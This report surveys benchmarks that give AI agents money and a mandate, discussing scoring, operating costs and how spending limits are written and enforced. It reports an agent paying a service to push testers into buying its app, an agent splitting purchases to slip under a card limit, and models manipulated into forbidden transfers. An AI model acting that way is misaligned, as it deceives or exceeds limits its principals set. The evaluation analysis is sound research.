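# Benchmarks for bounded economic action by AI agents, and whether one could become an industry standard

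## What bounded economic action means, and how its benchmarks began

In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare systems. Most benchmarks consist of questions or exercises. In a newer kind, an AI system receives some money, a limited mandate and a period of time, and is scored on what it has achieved with them by the end. "Bounded economic action" describes what the system does in such a test, but it is not an established term. Researchers often classify these tests as long-horizon evaluation, the study of how well AI systems keep performing over long stretches of work.

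### One agent, one vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, for example, an AI model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. It searches the internet for wholesalers, e-mails them, pays for stock, moves the goods from a storeroom into the machine and sets prices. It also owes a fee of $2 a day for the machine. If it fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row, the run (one complete attempt, from starting balance to final score) ends early. Otherwise the score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

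The model here acts as an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and changing things outside itself. An agent's design can be very simple. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the paper on the first version of the test, describes a loop in which a language model calls a tool, receives the result and calls another. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions.

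An economic action is a step that commits or moves something of value, such as buying, selling, pricing, hiring, paying or contracting. Ordering sixty cans from a wholesaler is an economic action, and so is cutting the price of a can by ten cents, but looking up the wholesaler is not.

The principal is the person or organisation that sets the agent's goal and limits and answers for the result. Economists use the word a little more loosely. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any stakeholder who deploys an AI agent, whether a shopper or a firm. In the vending test, the principal is a fictional company called Vendings and Stuff. A simulation can imitate the goal and limits well enough, but not the responsibility for the result, because nobody loses real money if the $500 disappears.

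The limits are what make the action bounded, and they come in several kinds:

- **Money.** The agent has $500 and whatever it earns.
- **Time.** It has one year, less if it stops paying the fee.
- **Permitted actions.** In a simulation these are mostly a matter of tools. An agent without a tool for borrowing cannot borrow.
- **Counterparties**, the people and firms with which the agent may deal. Andon Labs leaves this open: the agent can write to any supplier it finds, and some of them quote unreasonable prices or try to switch the goods.
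- **Approval thresholds**, amounts or types of decision above which the agent must ask a human first. Vendings and Stuff tells its agent to expect no further help or support, which leaves nobody to ask.
- **Reversibility.** A principal may give an agent a free hand with steps that it can undo and hold back the ones that it cannot. A bad price lasts until the agent changes it, while money paid to a supplier that then goes out of business may be gone for good.

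An action outside the limits is a violation, whether the principal stated the limit or it follows from law. The agent's budget excludes operating cost, which is the cost of running the agent itself, including model calls, tools, hosting and human help. According to Andon Labs, a simulated year of vending takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write).

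### Tests that put a price on work

The best-known "economic" benchmarks give an AI system work with a known value in the labour market and check whether the result is good enough, but they involve no budget.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these benchmarks. It covers the 44 mainly digital occupations with the largest wage bills in the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, usually reference files, and a deliverable that the expert produced. A task's dollar value is its average estimated completion time multiplied by the occupation's median hourly wage, so a seven-hour task in an occupation with a median wage of $50 an hour would be worth $350.

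But that price does not affect the main score, so a task worth thousands of dollars counts the same as one worth fifty. The score is a win rate, based on experts from the occupation comparing unlabelled deliverables side by side and choosing the better one. At publication, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with human experts' work.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, uses prices reported for actual work. It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork, with the hours and cost of each. The median project cost $200 and the mean was $632.60. The automation rate is the share of projects for which human evaluators decide that a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work.

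Two further measures bring the money in. "Dollars earned" adds up the human price of every project that the agent completed. "Autoflation" is the fall in the cost of the whole bundle if a buyer uses the cheapest method that works for each project:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(human cost, cheapest successful AI cost) / Σ human cost

where the AI cost counts as infinite if the AI failed. Suppose that there are two projects, priced at $200 and $800, and that an agent completes the small one for $10 and fails the large one. Its automation rate is 50%, it has earned $200, and autoflation is 1 − 810/1,000, or 19%. These are three quite different impressions of the same performance, and the automation rate, which is the one people quote, ignores price.

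*APEX-Agents* fits this group more loosely. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues at Mercor (2026) tie its 480 tasks to economic value through the choice of professions: investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The score is a pass rate on the first attempt, not a sum of money, and the top score at launch was 24.0%. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of the tools agents use, describes the benchmark as 33 "scenario worlds" of shared files and applications. In that study's own runs, a judge model checks each criterion separately, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them.

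Brand and Burnham (2026) considered what a high score on these tests would mean for actual jobs in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written in February for the research organisation Epoch AI. They expect progress on all three benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. But they think the tasks are too self-contained for even a saturated benchmark to show that AI had automated a profession from end to end.

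Brand and Burnham base their argument on how the tasks are given to the AI. In all three tests, it receives one fixed prompt and hands in one set of outputs, whereas an employee would go back and ask what the client had in mind. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only the information the task needs. APEX-Agents adds clutter, such as duplicate files and half-finished projects for other clients, which Brand and Burnham count in its favour, although they cannot say how realistic it is. None of the three places the task inside a company whose policies and strategy the worker has to keep in mind. Brand and Burnham would therefore expect saturation to change these professions roughly as coding agents have changed programming, with people doing less work by hand and more delegating and checking. Patwardhan and colleagues had already conceded much of this, describing their GDPval tasks as precisely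 specified and one-shot and reporting that performance fell when they gave the models less context.

Scores have changed since the review. In February the best result on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%, compared with 30% on APEX-Agents and 74% (wins plus ties) on GDPval, and Brand and Burnham expected the Remote Labor Index to take the longest to saturate. Some months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%; The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the same result as 16.1%. Some of that rise probably came from the harness, since the Center paired its newer models with a stronger one, and the launch runs had allowed only an hour per project with little of the relevant software installed. The rise doesn't resolve the objection about self-contained tasks, because the agents were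 still completing briefs that somebody else had written.

The designers had to leave out some kinds of work to get tasks this clean. Mazeika and colleagues dropped projects that required interaction with other people and work whose quality can be judged only later, such as search engine optimisation. GDPval leaves out communication between individuals. These exclusions make sense for comparing two deliverables, but they also remove most of what a shopkeeper does.

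### Tests that hand over the money

The alternative is to give the agent a budget and some discretion, and to score the outcome. The agent gets no specific task, so it has to work out what is worth doing, and it has to deal with the consequences of its early decisions. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that tests of single transactions end with the transaction, while a seller's choices affect stock and cash long afterwards.

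Dollar figures also measure something different when the agent holds the money. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, a human's wage or invoice sets the figure before the AI starts. Here, the figure is what the agent has at the end, which can be less than it started with. An agent that fails a freelance project scores zero on it, but one that runs a shop badly loses its principal's capital. In *Business Arena* (2026), where each agent runs a simulated cross-border shop with $80,000, 51% of runs across 15 models lost money, and only four models kept their starting capital intact in every trial. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, finished with a mean net worth of $188,488, but a principal with a single shop might care more about how often runs lose money.

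The idea of testing an AI this way goes back at least to 2023, when Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind who was then running the start-up Inflection AI, proposed a replacement for the Turing test. Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 that a machine passes if people cannot tell its written conversation from a human's. Chatbots had become good at conversation, but this showed little about their intelligence, and Suleyman wanted to measure what an AI can do. His "modern Turing test", in the book *The Coming Wave*, is to tell an AI to "make $1 million on Amazon in a few months" from an investment of $100,000.

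Suleyman changed the terms slightly as he repeated them. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023), which appeared before the book, has the AI devise an original product, draw up an e-commerce plan, find manufacturers and list the item for sale. In Marketplace's *It’s imperative* (2023), an interview from that September, the shop is "on Amazon or online somewhere", and Suleyman allows a little human intervention where the law requires it. He also says that making money is not necessarily the point, and that he wants to use the dollar to measure progress over time.

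Suleyman's forecast depends on how much human help he allows. Fortune reported that he expected an AI to pass within two years. In 80,000 Hours' *Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, he stressed that he had called this plausible in two years with minor human oversight, and that a human would still have to register the company and manage the bank account. The book gives one year for a version with a few minor human interventions and three to five years, or between 2026 and 2028, for a fully autonomous one.

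Anyone who wanted to turn Suleyman's proposal into a benchmark had to fill in several missing rules. He set the stake and the target but didn't specify how many months "a few" is, how much help still counts as minor, or how many attempts the AI gets. The number of attempts is probably the most serious omission. One reckless bet in twenty might produce a tenfold return in a few months, so passing once wouldn't show whether the agent had managed the money well or had just been lucky. He also set no penalty for an agent that reaches the million by cheating its suppliers.

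The first Vending-Bench, of February 2025, has a similar setup with one two-hundredth of the stake, but Backlund and Petersson built it for different reasons. They wanted to measure long-term coherence, an agent's ability to keep acting sensibly over thousands of steps. They chose a business in which each step is easy, so that a failure would suggest the agent had lost track of what it was doing, not that a step was too hard. They also had a safety motive, because many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI require the AI to acquire capital. They wanted a way to detect that ability early, though they acknowledged that developers might use the test to improve it.

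Many successors appeared in 2026, and most keep the same plan but change the business. *YC-Bench* (2026) gives the agent a start-up with $200,000 and a year to run it. *CEO-Bench* (2026) uses a subscription-software company that starts with no customers and $1 million in cash, and scores the agent on its cash at the end of 500 simulated days. *KiranaBench* (2026) uses a neighbourhood shop over 30 days and mainly measures the change in net worth. *AutoVend* lists several more, including one with a supermarket and one with a group of online stores that share a warehouse.

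Other benchmarks put many agents into one market, so an agent's result also depends on its rivals. In *Market-Bench* (2026), twenty retailers bid against one another for stock. *CoffeeBench* (2026) simulates an economy of firms whose agents all receive the same rules and no advice on strategy. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tests only payment decisions, with small budgets and simulated sellers. Make Me a Million-Bench, whose name recalls Suleyman's target, uses real money.

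### What such a test can be for

These tests serve different readers, so this report distinguishes research benchmarks, product benchmarks and industry standards. A research benchmark is for scientific study or improving models, not for deciding whether to deploy them. A product benchmark measures how reliable an agent is for one purpose, for the use of buyers and deployers. The benchmarking consortium MLCommons also distinguishes research benchmarks from product benchmarks. An industry standard is a test that competing firms, buyers or regulators accept as the common reference, whether by habit, agreement or formal adoption.

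Judging by its makers' stated aims, the first Vending-Bench is a research benchmark. The subtitle of *Agent Money Benchmark*, "Can AI Agents Be Trusted to Spend Money?", is a question a buyer would ask, but its results include one scored run per configuration and task, which gives a buyer little evidence. Its developer, BlockRun, also operates the gateway through which the benchmark reaches the models. Demand for better answers seems likely to grow. Shahidi and colleagues expect people who hire AI agents to want to know where those agents fail, and to consult benchmarks as well as word of mouth, with a justified worry that somebody has gamed the scores.

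## Choosing what to score and what to count as a cost

The obvious way to score an agent that has run a business is by how much money is left. That amount can be defined in several ways, and the choice of definition can change which agent ranks first.

### What the agent ends up with

Vending-Bench 2 and CEO-Bench both score final cash. Anyone can check a bank balance, and an agent can't improve it with an optimistic valuation. But this score rewards an agent for turning everything into cash before the deadline. *LemonadeBench* (Vyas, 2025) gives a model $1,000 and a simulated lemonade stand for 30 days, with instructions to finish with as much cash in the bank as possible. Its analysis counts leftover ingredients as a loss. That is fair for a stand that closes on day 30, but in a shop that stays open, the same rule would favour an owner who had stopped reordering over one who kept the shelves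 full.

KiranaBench and Business Arena score net worth, which adds the value of stock to cash and so removes the incentive to empty the shelves. But the benchmark then needs a way to value the stock. Suppose an agent spends $400 of its $500 on soda that nobody wants. If the benchmark values stock at purchase cost, the agent still has a net worth of $500 and scores the same as one that bought nothing. If it values stock at the retail price, the agent can raise its score just by raising its prices. The safest choice is probably the price a wholesaler would pay on the last day, although a simulation needs an extra rule to set that price.

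Return on the starting budget, which is the gain divided by the initial stake, can mislead when used to compare tests with different stakes because it favors businesses that need little capital. The best model in LemonadeBench, OpenAI's o3, made $13,301 from $1,000, a return of 1,330%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's winning average in Business Arena works out at 136%. These figures don't show that o3 was ten times better as a trader. A lemonade stand's profit depends mostly on how many people walk past, so if o3 had started with $10,000, the same decisions would have returned 133%.

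A fourth option is to divide the agent's profit by the best achievable result. LemonadeBench is simple enough for Vyas to calculate one. At a price of p dollars, an average hour brings 50 − 10p customers, and the ingredients for a cup cost $0.37. Hourly profit before the cost of opening is therefore

π(p) = (50 − 10p)(p − 0.37)

which peaks at a price of about $2.69. At that price, 23.1 customers an hour bring in $2.32 each, or $53.59 together. Some hours are busier than others, so Vyas weights each of the 15 opening hours, from 0.3 at six in the morning to 1.5 at noon. The weights add up to 13.1. Each open hour also costs $5, which makes the best daily profit 53.59 × 13.1 − 75 = $627.03, or $18,811 over 30 days. By this measure o3 achieved 70.7% of the optimum and the weakest model, GPT-4.1 nano, 6.3%.

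A known optimum also helps to explain why an agent did badly, which final cash alone does not show. GPT-4.1 mini sold lemonade at an average of $1.00 a cup, and Vyas estimates that underpricing cost it $8,127. GPT-4.1 nano charged a more sensible $2.22 but kept running out of ingredients and turned away 80% of its customers, which cost it $9,004.

The percentage is only approximate, however. The $18,811 is calculated assuming perfect knowledge of demand from the first day, but the models have to discover demand by trying out prices, so even an agent that learned as fast as possible would lose some profit to its experiments and score below 100%. Vyas also notes that the figure slightly understates the maximum because it ignores savings from buying ingredients on cheap days. The bigger limitation is that a real market has no known optimum, so this measure works only in fairly simple simulations.

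### What the agent used up

An agent can also get its result by using other people's time. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that an agent called Luna set up for Andon Labs on a budget of under $100,000. Luna chose the merchandise and hired the staff, but people at Andon Labs helped with the lease signing and permits. A cash score leaves out such help unless the principal puts a price on the hours.

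Counting human help as a cost rewards self-reliance, sometimes too much. An agent that asks its principal before signing a bad contract would score worse than one that signs without asking. Help is also easy to miss when staff open accounts and arrange permissions before the start, or when outsiders do the agent a favour. A benchmark can address some of these problems by charging for help and also reporting the hours alongside the financial result, so that readers who disagree with the assumed wage can substitute their own.

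Human help is one part of operating cost. For the rest, a useful starting point comes from Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. They study the prospect of AI systems that pay for their own continued operation without a human sponsor. In their terms, an agent funds itself when

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

over some chosen period, such as a day or a week. The terms are:

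- E[R], the expected revenue, meaning the average over the possible outcomes and not the revenue of one lucky run.
- C_inf, the cost of inference, which is the computation a model performs each time the agent calls it. Developers usually charge for it by the token.
- C_tool, the cost of external tools and of other AI services that the agent calls.
- C_cloud, the cost of renting computers and storage.
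- C_tx, transaction fees. Qu and colleagues have cryptocurrency in mind, but card and bank fees would belong here too.
- C_retry, the overhead from failures, such as model calls that the agent wasted and had to repeat.

The formula needs adjusting before it can serve as a scoring rule. Qu and colleagues define R as total revenue, which suits an agent that sells its own digital work, but a shop also has to pay for its goods. If an agent sells $1,000 worth of drinks that cost it $980 and spends $50 on inference, it satisfies the formula but loses $30. A benchmark for shops should therefore replace R with revenue minus the cost of goods and other business spending. It should also avoid counting retries twice, since the inference bill normally includes failed calls. The formula has no term for human help because the agents it covers are supposed to work without it.

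A small difference in cost can determine whether an agent breaks even. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that reportedly earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts, and a different system that costs about a dollar an hour to run. An agent with those earnings and that cost would make $32 in a week of non-stop work, but at $1.25 an hour it would lose $10. They say the lack of comprehensive benchmarks that measure revenue and operating cost together makes it harder to judge whether agents can support themselves.

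One reason to leave operating cost out of the score is that it can change even when the agent does not. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% and GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% (Willison, 2026). An agent that used $110 worth of Luna to earn $100 would have lost $10 the day before the cut and made $78 the day after, with the same decisions. Operating cost also depends on the harness. According to ZenML's *Long-Running Autonomous Agent Evaluation in Simulated and Real-World Business Environments*, Andon Labs made Vending-Bench 2 much cheaper to run by adding prompt caching, which lets a provider reuse its processing of text the model has already read.

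Another problem with simulations is that the revenue is imaginary but the operating cost is real. At an assumed price of $10 per million, the 60 to 100 million output tokens of a Vending-Bench 2 run would cost $600 to $1,000, more than the agent's whole stake. Subtracting this from simulated sales would give a result that depends largely on how many customers the designers chose to simulate. It makes more sense for a simulation to report operating cost separately, with the token counts and the date of the price list. When the money is real, the principal pays both the agent's business expenses and its operating cost, and so needs the combined figure.

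### One day, one app and several losses

*We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a July 2026 experiment in which the research group Bottleneck Labs gave Saul, an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an existing business for 24 hours. The business was GutCheck, a simple iPhone app with 61 users. Saul had $250 in a bank account, $100 on a virtual card, its own computer and unlimited tokens.

褚 (2026), in *GPT-5.6当老板*, describes the app as a toilet diary for people with irritable bowel syndrome and gives Saul's instructions in full. According to the instructions, the run was a final review of the company, which would close permanently unless revenue and user numbers grew significantly. Neither money left in the bank nor results after the deadline would count.

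Saul made some useful changes to the code and then spent most of the day looking for ways to advertise. Websites' bot defences blocked many of its attempts. It eventually paid TestFi, a user-testing service, $99.50 for a campaign in which 50 testers would be encouraged to pay for the app. At the end, the balance was $250.50, and the app had 66 users and no new revenue.

The balance fell by $99.50, exactly the price of the campaign, but the headline puts Saul's loss at $447, which leaves a difference of $347.50 to explain. *Nous avons confié à GPT 5.6-Sol une vraie entreprise*, a French article about the experiment, objects that Bottleneck Labs never justifies the $447 figure and that its own numbers support a loss of only $99.50.

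Inference costs most likely explain the gap. Saul's tokens were unlimited, so their cost did not come out of the $350. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), which reports a later experiment, adds about $2,800 of inference to $360 of transactions to get a loss of nearly $3,200, so the group does count losses this way. Saul's run used 320.7 million prompt tokens, or about 284,000 for each of its 1,129 tool calls, presumably because the harness sent the model a long history at each step. Inference would account for the whole gap if it cost about $1.08 per million prompt tokens, including output. The seven-model experiment used 274 million input tokens, and its inference cost roughly $10 per million of them. At that rate, Saul's inference would have cost nearly $3,300. But that rate is an average over seven models, and prompt caching can make a long, repeated history much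 cheaper. This reconstruction therefore shows only that inference could account for the gap.

The result depends on the accounting rule as follows:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change in cash | 250.50 − 350 | −$99.50 |
| Change in net worth, with the unused campaign valued at cost | 250.50 + 99.50 − 350 | $0 |
| Leftover cash counts for nothing | 0 − 350 | −$350 |
| Change in cash, minus $347.50 for inference | −99.50 − 347.50 | −$447 |
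| The same, minus two hours of staff time at an assumed $50 an hour | −447 − 100 | −$547 |
| Change in cash, minus inference at the average rate of the seven-model experiment | −99.50 − about 3,300 | about −$3,400 |

The $0 follows from ordinary bookkeeping, although it may look like a trick. 褚 reports that TestFi was preparing to send the app to its testers when the 24 hours ran out. Saul had paid for a service it had not yet received, and an accountant would normally record that prepayment as an asset. It is less clear that the campaign was worth $99.50, because its purpose was to pay people to become customers.

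If the run had lasted a little longer, some of those testers might have bought subscriptions, and Saul would have had revenue to report. A benchmark therefore needs a rule that excludes sales that the agent financed itself. Bottleneck Labs applied such a rule in the seven-model experiment when it left out $5 that an agent had paid itself.

The loss is 28% of the $350 if only cash counts and 128% if inference is included. An agent can lose more than its whole stake when somebody else pays for its tokens, so a benchmark should calculate the return on everything the principal put at risk, including the inference budget.

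None of these dollar figures quite measures what Saul was told to achieve. It was instructed to grow revenue and users, and to treat the cash as worthless once the day was over. It gained five users, an increase of 8%, and earned nothing. That is a poor result, but it makes little sense to judge an agent by a bank balance it was told to disregard. The choice of rule matters less for the break-even condition here, because with no revenue and a positive operating cost, Saul fails it whatever the tokens cost.

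### When doing nothing comes first

An agent that did nothing all day would have finished with $350 and beaten Saul. In any test where all the active agents lose money, an idle agent will rank first on final cash, net worth and return. Subtracting operating cost increases its lead, because it uses few tokens.

An idle agent can outrank active ones that lose money. Just over half the runs in Business Arena lost money, so an agent that could keep its starting capital at no charge would have outranked them. In the seven-model experiment, one agent did nothing for more than 50 hours, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026). Whether idleness improves an agent's rank depends on the design of the business. In LemonadeBench, a closed stand costs nothing, but every model that Vyas tested made a profit, so an idle one would have come last. In Vending-Bench 2, the daily fee of $2 would use up an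 idle agent's $500 in 250 days.

Idleness is hard to score because it is sometimes the right decision. If every available venture is likely to lose money, a sensible principal would want the agent to leave it in the bank. But the final balance is the same whether the agent considered the options and declined them or never worked out how to start.

One remedy is a minimum-activity rule, which disqualifies agents that make too few sales or spend too small a share of their budget. This reliably gets rid of idle agents, but it forces agents to act even when acting is a mistake, and it encourages pointless transactions. Saul's instructions amounted to a severe version of the rule, because they made unspent money worthless. Some of the online commenters 褚 quotes compared Saul's position to that of a company department that must use up its budget or have it cut the following year, and they thought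 buying users was a rational response. Others replied that pressure doesn't excuse deception and that Saul could have said the task was impossible.

Bottleneck Labs also used a milder method, a loop that regularly sent Saul the message "continue". This prompts an agent to keep working without requiring it to spend anything. However, each message adds to the token bill, and the agent can still choose to wait.

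A human baseline, which gives people the same money, time and tools as the agent, can help show whether there was a profit to be made. If the people make a profit, the idle agent missed an opportunity. If they lose money as well, the test was probably too hard or too short. But the baseline doesn't remove the idle agent from the top of the table, since a person who loses $50 also ranks below it. Human baselines are expensive, and the benchmark's designers have to decide whether to count the person's time as an operating cost. At $50 an hour, 24 hours of human work on GutCheck would have cost $1,200, far more than the $347.50 that Saul's inference probably cost.

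The third remedy is to require a return of, say, 10% on the agent's stake. An idle agent then fails, but an agent close to the deadline has a reason to gamble. Suppose it still has its original $300 and needs $330. It will fail if it keeps the money, but it has a 20% chance of passing if it stakes it all on a bet that pays $400 one time in five and otherwise nothing, even though that bet is worth only $80 on average. Designers could remove this incentive by subtracting the required $30 from every score instead of setting a pass mark, but that lowers all the scores equally and leaves the idle agent in first place.

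The least harmful solution is probably to include doing nothing as an entry in the results, with its own balance and operating cost, so that readers can see which agents did better. If none did, ranking the agents by their losses mostly shows which of them acted least, and the benchmark should report that they all failed instead of naming a winner. A human baseline is also valuable if the organisers can afford one.

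### How long the run should last

A short run makes investment look like waste. Suppose one agent spends $60,000 fitting out a shop that then earns $2,500 a month, while another spends and earns nothing. The first agent is $45,000 behind after six months, level after two years and $30,000 ahead after three. Andon Market has a three-year lease, so a cash score taken in its first few months would be little evidence of whether opening the shop was a good idea.

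Twenty-four hours is short by this standard. Several commenters in 褚's article pointed out that a new business normally needs weeks or months to develop a product, try ways of selling it and see whether customers stay. They doubted that a human founder could reliably increase revenue in a day.

An agent that knows its deadline also acts differently as the deadline approaches. Saul changed the price of GutCheck six times in its last 12 hours. It began with a discounted subscription at $4.99 a year, a reasonable offer that might have brought renewals, and ended by making the app free to attract more downloads. An owner who expected to still be running the app the following week would have had less reason to make it free.

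The simplest answer is a longer run, ideally long enough for the business's typical investments to pay off, but inference makes long runs expensive. If the estimate of $347.50 a day is right, 30 days of Saul would cost more than $10,000 in model calls for one run of one model. Valuing unfinished investments on the last day is cheaper but brings back the problem of pricing them. Designers could also keep the exact end date from the agent, which would discourage last-minute manoeuvres but make planning harder.

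A benchmark could also stop the agent at the deadline and keep the books open for another month. Late deliveries, subscription renewals, refunds and unpaid bills would then count towards the score. The organisers would have to wait longer for results, and somebody would have to fill the outstanding orders, which would increase the amount of human help the agent receives.

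## Setting the agent's limits and testing whether it keeps them

A final balance does not show whether the agent stayed within its limits. Two agents can both finish the year with $8,000 even if one exceeded its purchasing limit or agreed with a competitor to raise prices. To tell them apart, a benchmark needs written limits and a way to detect violations.

### Enforced and respected limits

A principal can keep its agent from spending more than $100 on any one purchase by giving it a card that declines larger payments. This is an enforced limit, which holds whatever the agent decides. The principal can instead give the agent an unrestricted card and tell it not to go above $100. This is a respected limit, which holds only if the agent follows it. Most laws work like respected limits, in that an e-mail program, for example, doesn't stop an agent from proposing an illegal deal.

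A limit tests an agent only if the agent could break it. If every agent in a benchmark has a card that declines payments above $100, they will all have a perfect record because of the card, whether or not they would have kept to the limit without it.

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested the same attacks on AI models with and without a program that checked each requested transfer against the agent's permissions. The attacks came from a public competition in which people tried to talk a payment agent in a simulated bank into breaking its payment rules. Uchibeke replayed their 4,371 attempts against 14 models. Without the check, every transfer that a model requested went ahead. Under the policies that allowed some recipients and forbade others, the models paid a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 evaluations without the check and in none of 69,297 with it. The models requested a transfer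 in about 37% of evaluations either way, so the check blocked payments without changing how often the models requested them. Uchibeke works for APort Technologies and helped create the specification behind the check, but the result is unsurprising because a correctly configured check should block forbidden payments.

An enforced limit can still provide some evidence about the agent if the benchmark records blocked attempts, but their meaning depends on what the agent had been told. In one configuration, Uchibeke gave the agent no permission to pay anyone, but told it in the prompt to call the transfer tool and that a guard would intercept the call. When Uchibeke removed the guard, 5,362 of 22,320 evaluations included a successful payment. Those payments are poor evidence of recklessness because the models had been told that trying was safe.

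Enforcement can also leave gaps. An agent that wants to spend $240 can get around the card's $100 limit per payment by making three payments of $80, even though the principal presumably wanted to prevent a $240 purchase. A daily ceiling would help, but the agent could spread the payments over three days, so the principal still has to rely on the agent to respect the purpose of the limit.

To respect a limit, an agent has to be able to check it. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes an agent that has to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The resort's page gives a nightly rate that includes a mandatory charge but doesn't mention tax, so the agent cannot work out the total. If it books the room and the bill exceeds the budget, it has broken the limit without a fair chance to keep it. A benchmark should either make the total discoverable or tell the agent what to do when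 it isn't, such as declining the offer or asking the principal.

### Writing the limits down

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for organisations that deploy agents, provides one model for writing down an agent's limits. It introduces the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a document that an organisation completes for each workflow that uses an agent. The profile has seven sections, from the agent's identity to the approvals for its release, and two of them are especially useful for a benchmark.

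The section on authority sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. It also contains a register of consequential events, meaning those with significant legal, financial or other effects. For each event, the organisation records why it matters, whether anyone can reverse it, what check it needs, who approves it and where to send problems. The section on controls assigns a technical enforcement point to every boundary.

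The designers of a shop benchmark could adapt this as follows. The limits in the table are invented.

| Limit | Class | How it holds | Evidence of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No single payment above $100 | Prohibited | The card enforces it | None possible, but the card logs declined attempts |
| No splitting of purchases to stay below $100 | Prohibited | The agent must respect it | Several payments to one supplier for one order |
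| No contract longer than a month without approval | Conditional | The agent must respect it | A signed contract with no earlier approval |
| No agreements with competitors on prices | Prohibited by law | The agent must respect it | E-mails, compared with later prices |

The World Economic Forum advises organisations to leave as little as possible to the agent's choice. That is sensible for a company giving an agent access to its bank account, but a benchmark that followed the advice completely would mostly test the controls rather than the agent. Its designers should therefore write the same list of limits but deliberately leave some of them unenforced. A ban on price agreements would be hard to enforce anyway, because blocking all e-mail between competitors would also prevent lawful trade.

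Conditional actions need a supervisor to approve or refuse them. The World Economic Forum warns that supervisors who face too many requests may start approving them routinely. A simulated supervisor who always agrees would similarly make asking a formality. It would be better for the simulated supervisor to refuse some requests, so that the benchmark can also measure whether the agent accepts a refusal.

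### Agents that buy data for a few cents

*Agent Money Benchmark* tests agents' restraint in single purchases. Its developer, BlockRun, gave 12 models 80 payment tasks and 76 research questions. In each, the agent works for a client who sets a budget for buying data. The budgets in the published examples are between two and six cents. The payments are real transfers of USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, but the simulated sellers in the payment tasks all share one wallet.

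Of the payment tasks, 27 mainly test calculation and accounting, 27 test buying data within a budget, and 26 involve dishonest sellers. A program checks the agent's answer, expense report and payments, comparing each charge with the seller's quote and what was delivered. BlockRun counts budget errors but does not explain whether the wallet would refuse an overspend, so agents may have stayed within budget in some cases only because the wallet enforced the limit.

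The models failed 175 of their 960 payment runs, and 119 of those failures included a payment or budget error. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of the 80 tasks without any such error, while GPT-6 Luna passed only 36. Budgets were not the main difficulty. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 budget tasks but only 7 of the 26 with dishonest sellers. Across all models, agents accepted a quote above the list price in 60 of 343 cases, and paid again for data they had already bought in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller asked them to.

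One published task shows how strict the scoring is. The client wants a valuation of three companies and the result of some bets, and allows $0.024 for data. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both made 12 purchases at $0.001 each. A seller then asked both of them to pay again for a sheet of company data. Opus refused, bought the sheet elsewhere for $0.010, and passed with a total of $0.022. Sonnet paid the seller another $0.001 and failed with a total of $0.013.

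A client could reasonably question this result. Both agents stayed within the budget, both in effect paid for the same sheet twice, and the one that failed spent $0.009 less. The published instructions set a budget but don't forbid repeat charges. But Sonnet paid again all nine times a seller tried to charge it twice, while Opus refused all nine times. Paying repeat charges is a bad habit in an agent that may later handle larger invoices. The benchmark should test for it, but if paying a repeat charge means failing the task, the agent's mandate should forbid it.

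BlockRun also estimates how much each model wastes per $100, with half of the money going to payment tasks and half to research. The estimates range from $21.0 for Claude Fable 5.2 to $70.8 for GPT-6 Luna. A failed payment task counts as waste at its full cost, including inference, so a duplicate charge of a tenth of a cent can turn a whole run into waste. Research answers count as waste in proportion to the marks they miss. The estimates are therefore not a measure of money lost to dishonest sellers. Fable, for example, made no payment or budget errors, and $19.60 of its $21.0 comes from imperfect research.

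Each model had only one scored run per task, so the order at the top is uncertain. A score of 79 out of 80 has a 95% confidence interval of 93% to 100%. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each passed 78, with an interval of 91% to 99%. These intervals don't measure how often a model would act differently on a second attempt at the same task. BlockRun also operates the model gateway, which is another reason for an independent group to repeat the test.

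### What a payment check can catch

BlockRun recommends checking receipts and prices before each payment. Software can do some of this checking, which would enforce a limit instead of relying on the agent to respect it. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) measures how well such software works. It tests fraud detectors placed around a spending agent, not the agent's own conduct. Srivastava and Paul, who built the benchmark, generated artificial payment records based on statistics from a real payment service and added twenty types of fraud and other misconduct. They set their detectors to flag at most about 10% of honest sessions.

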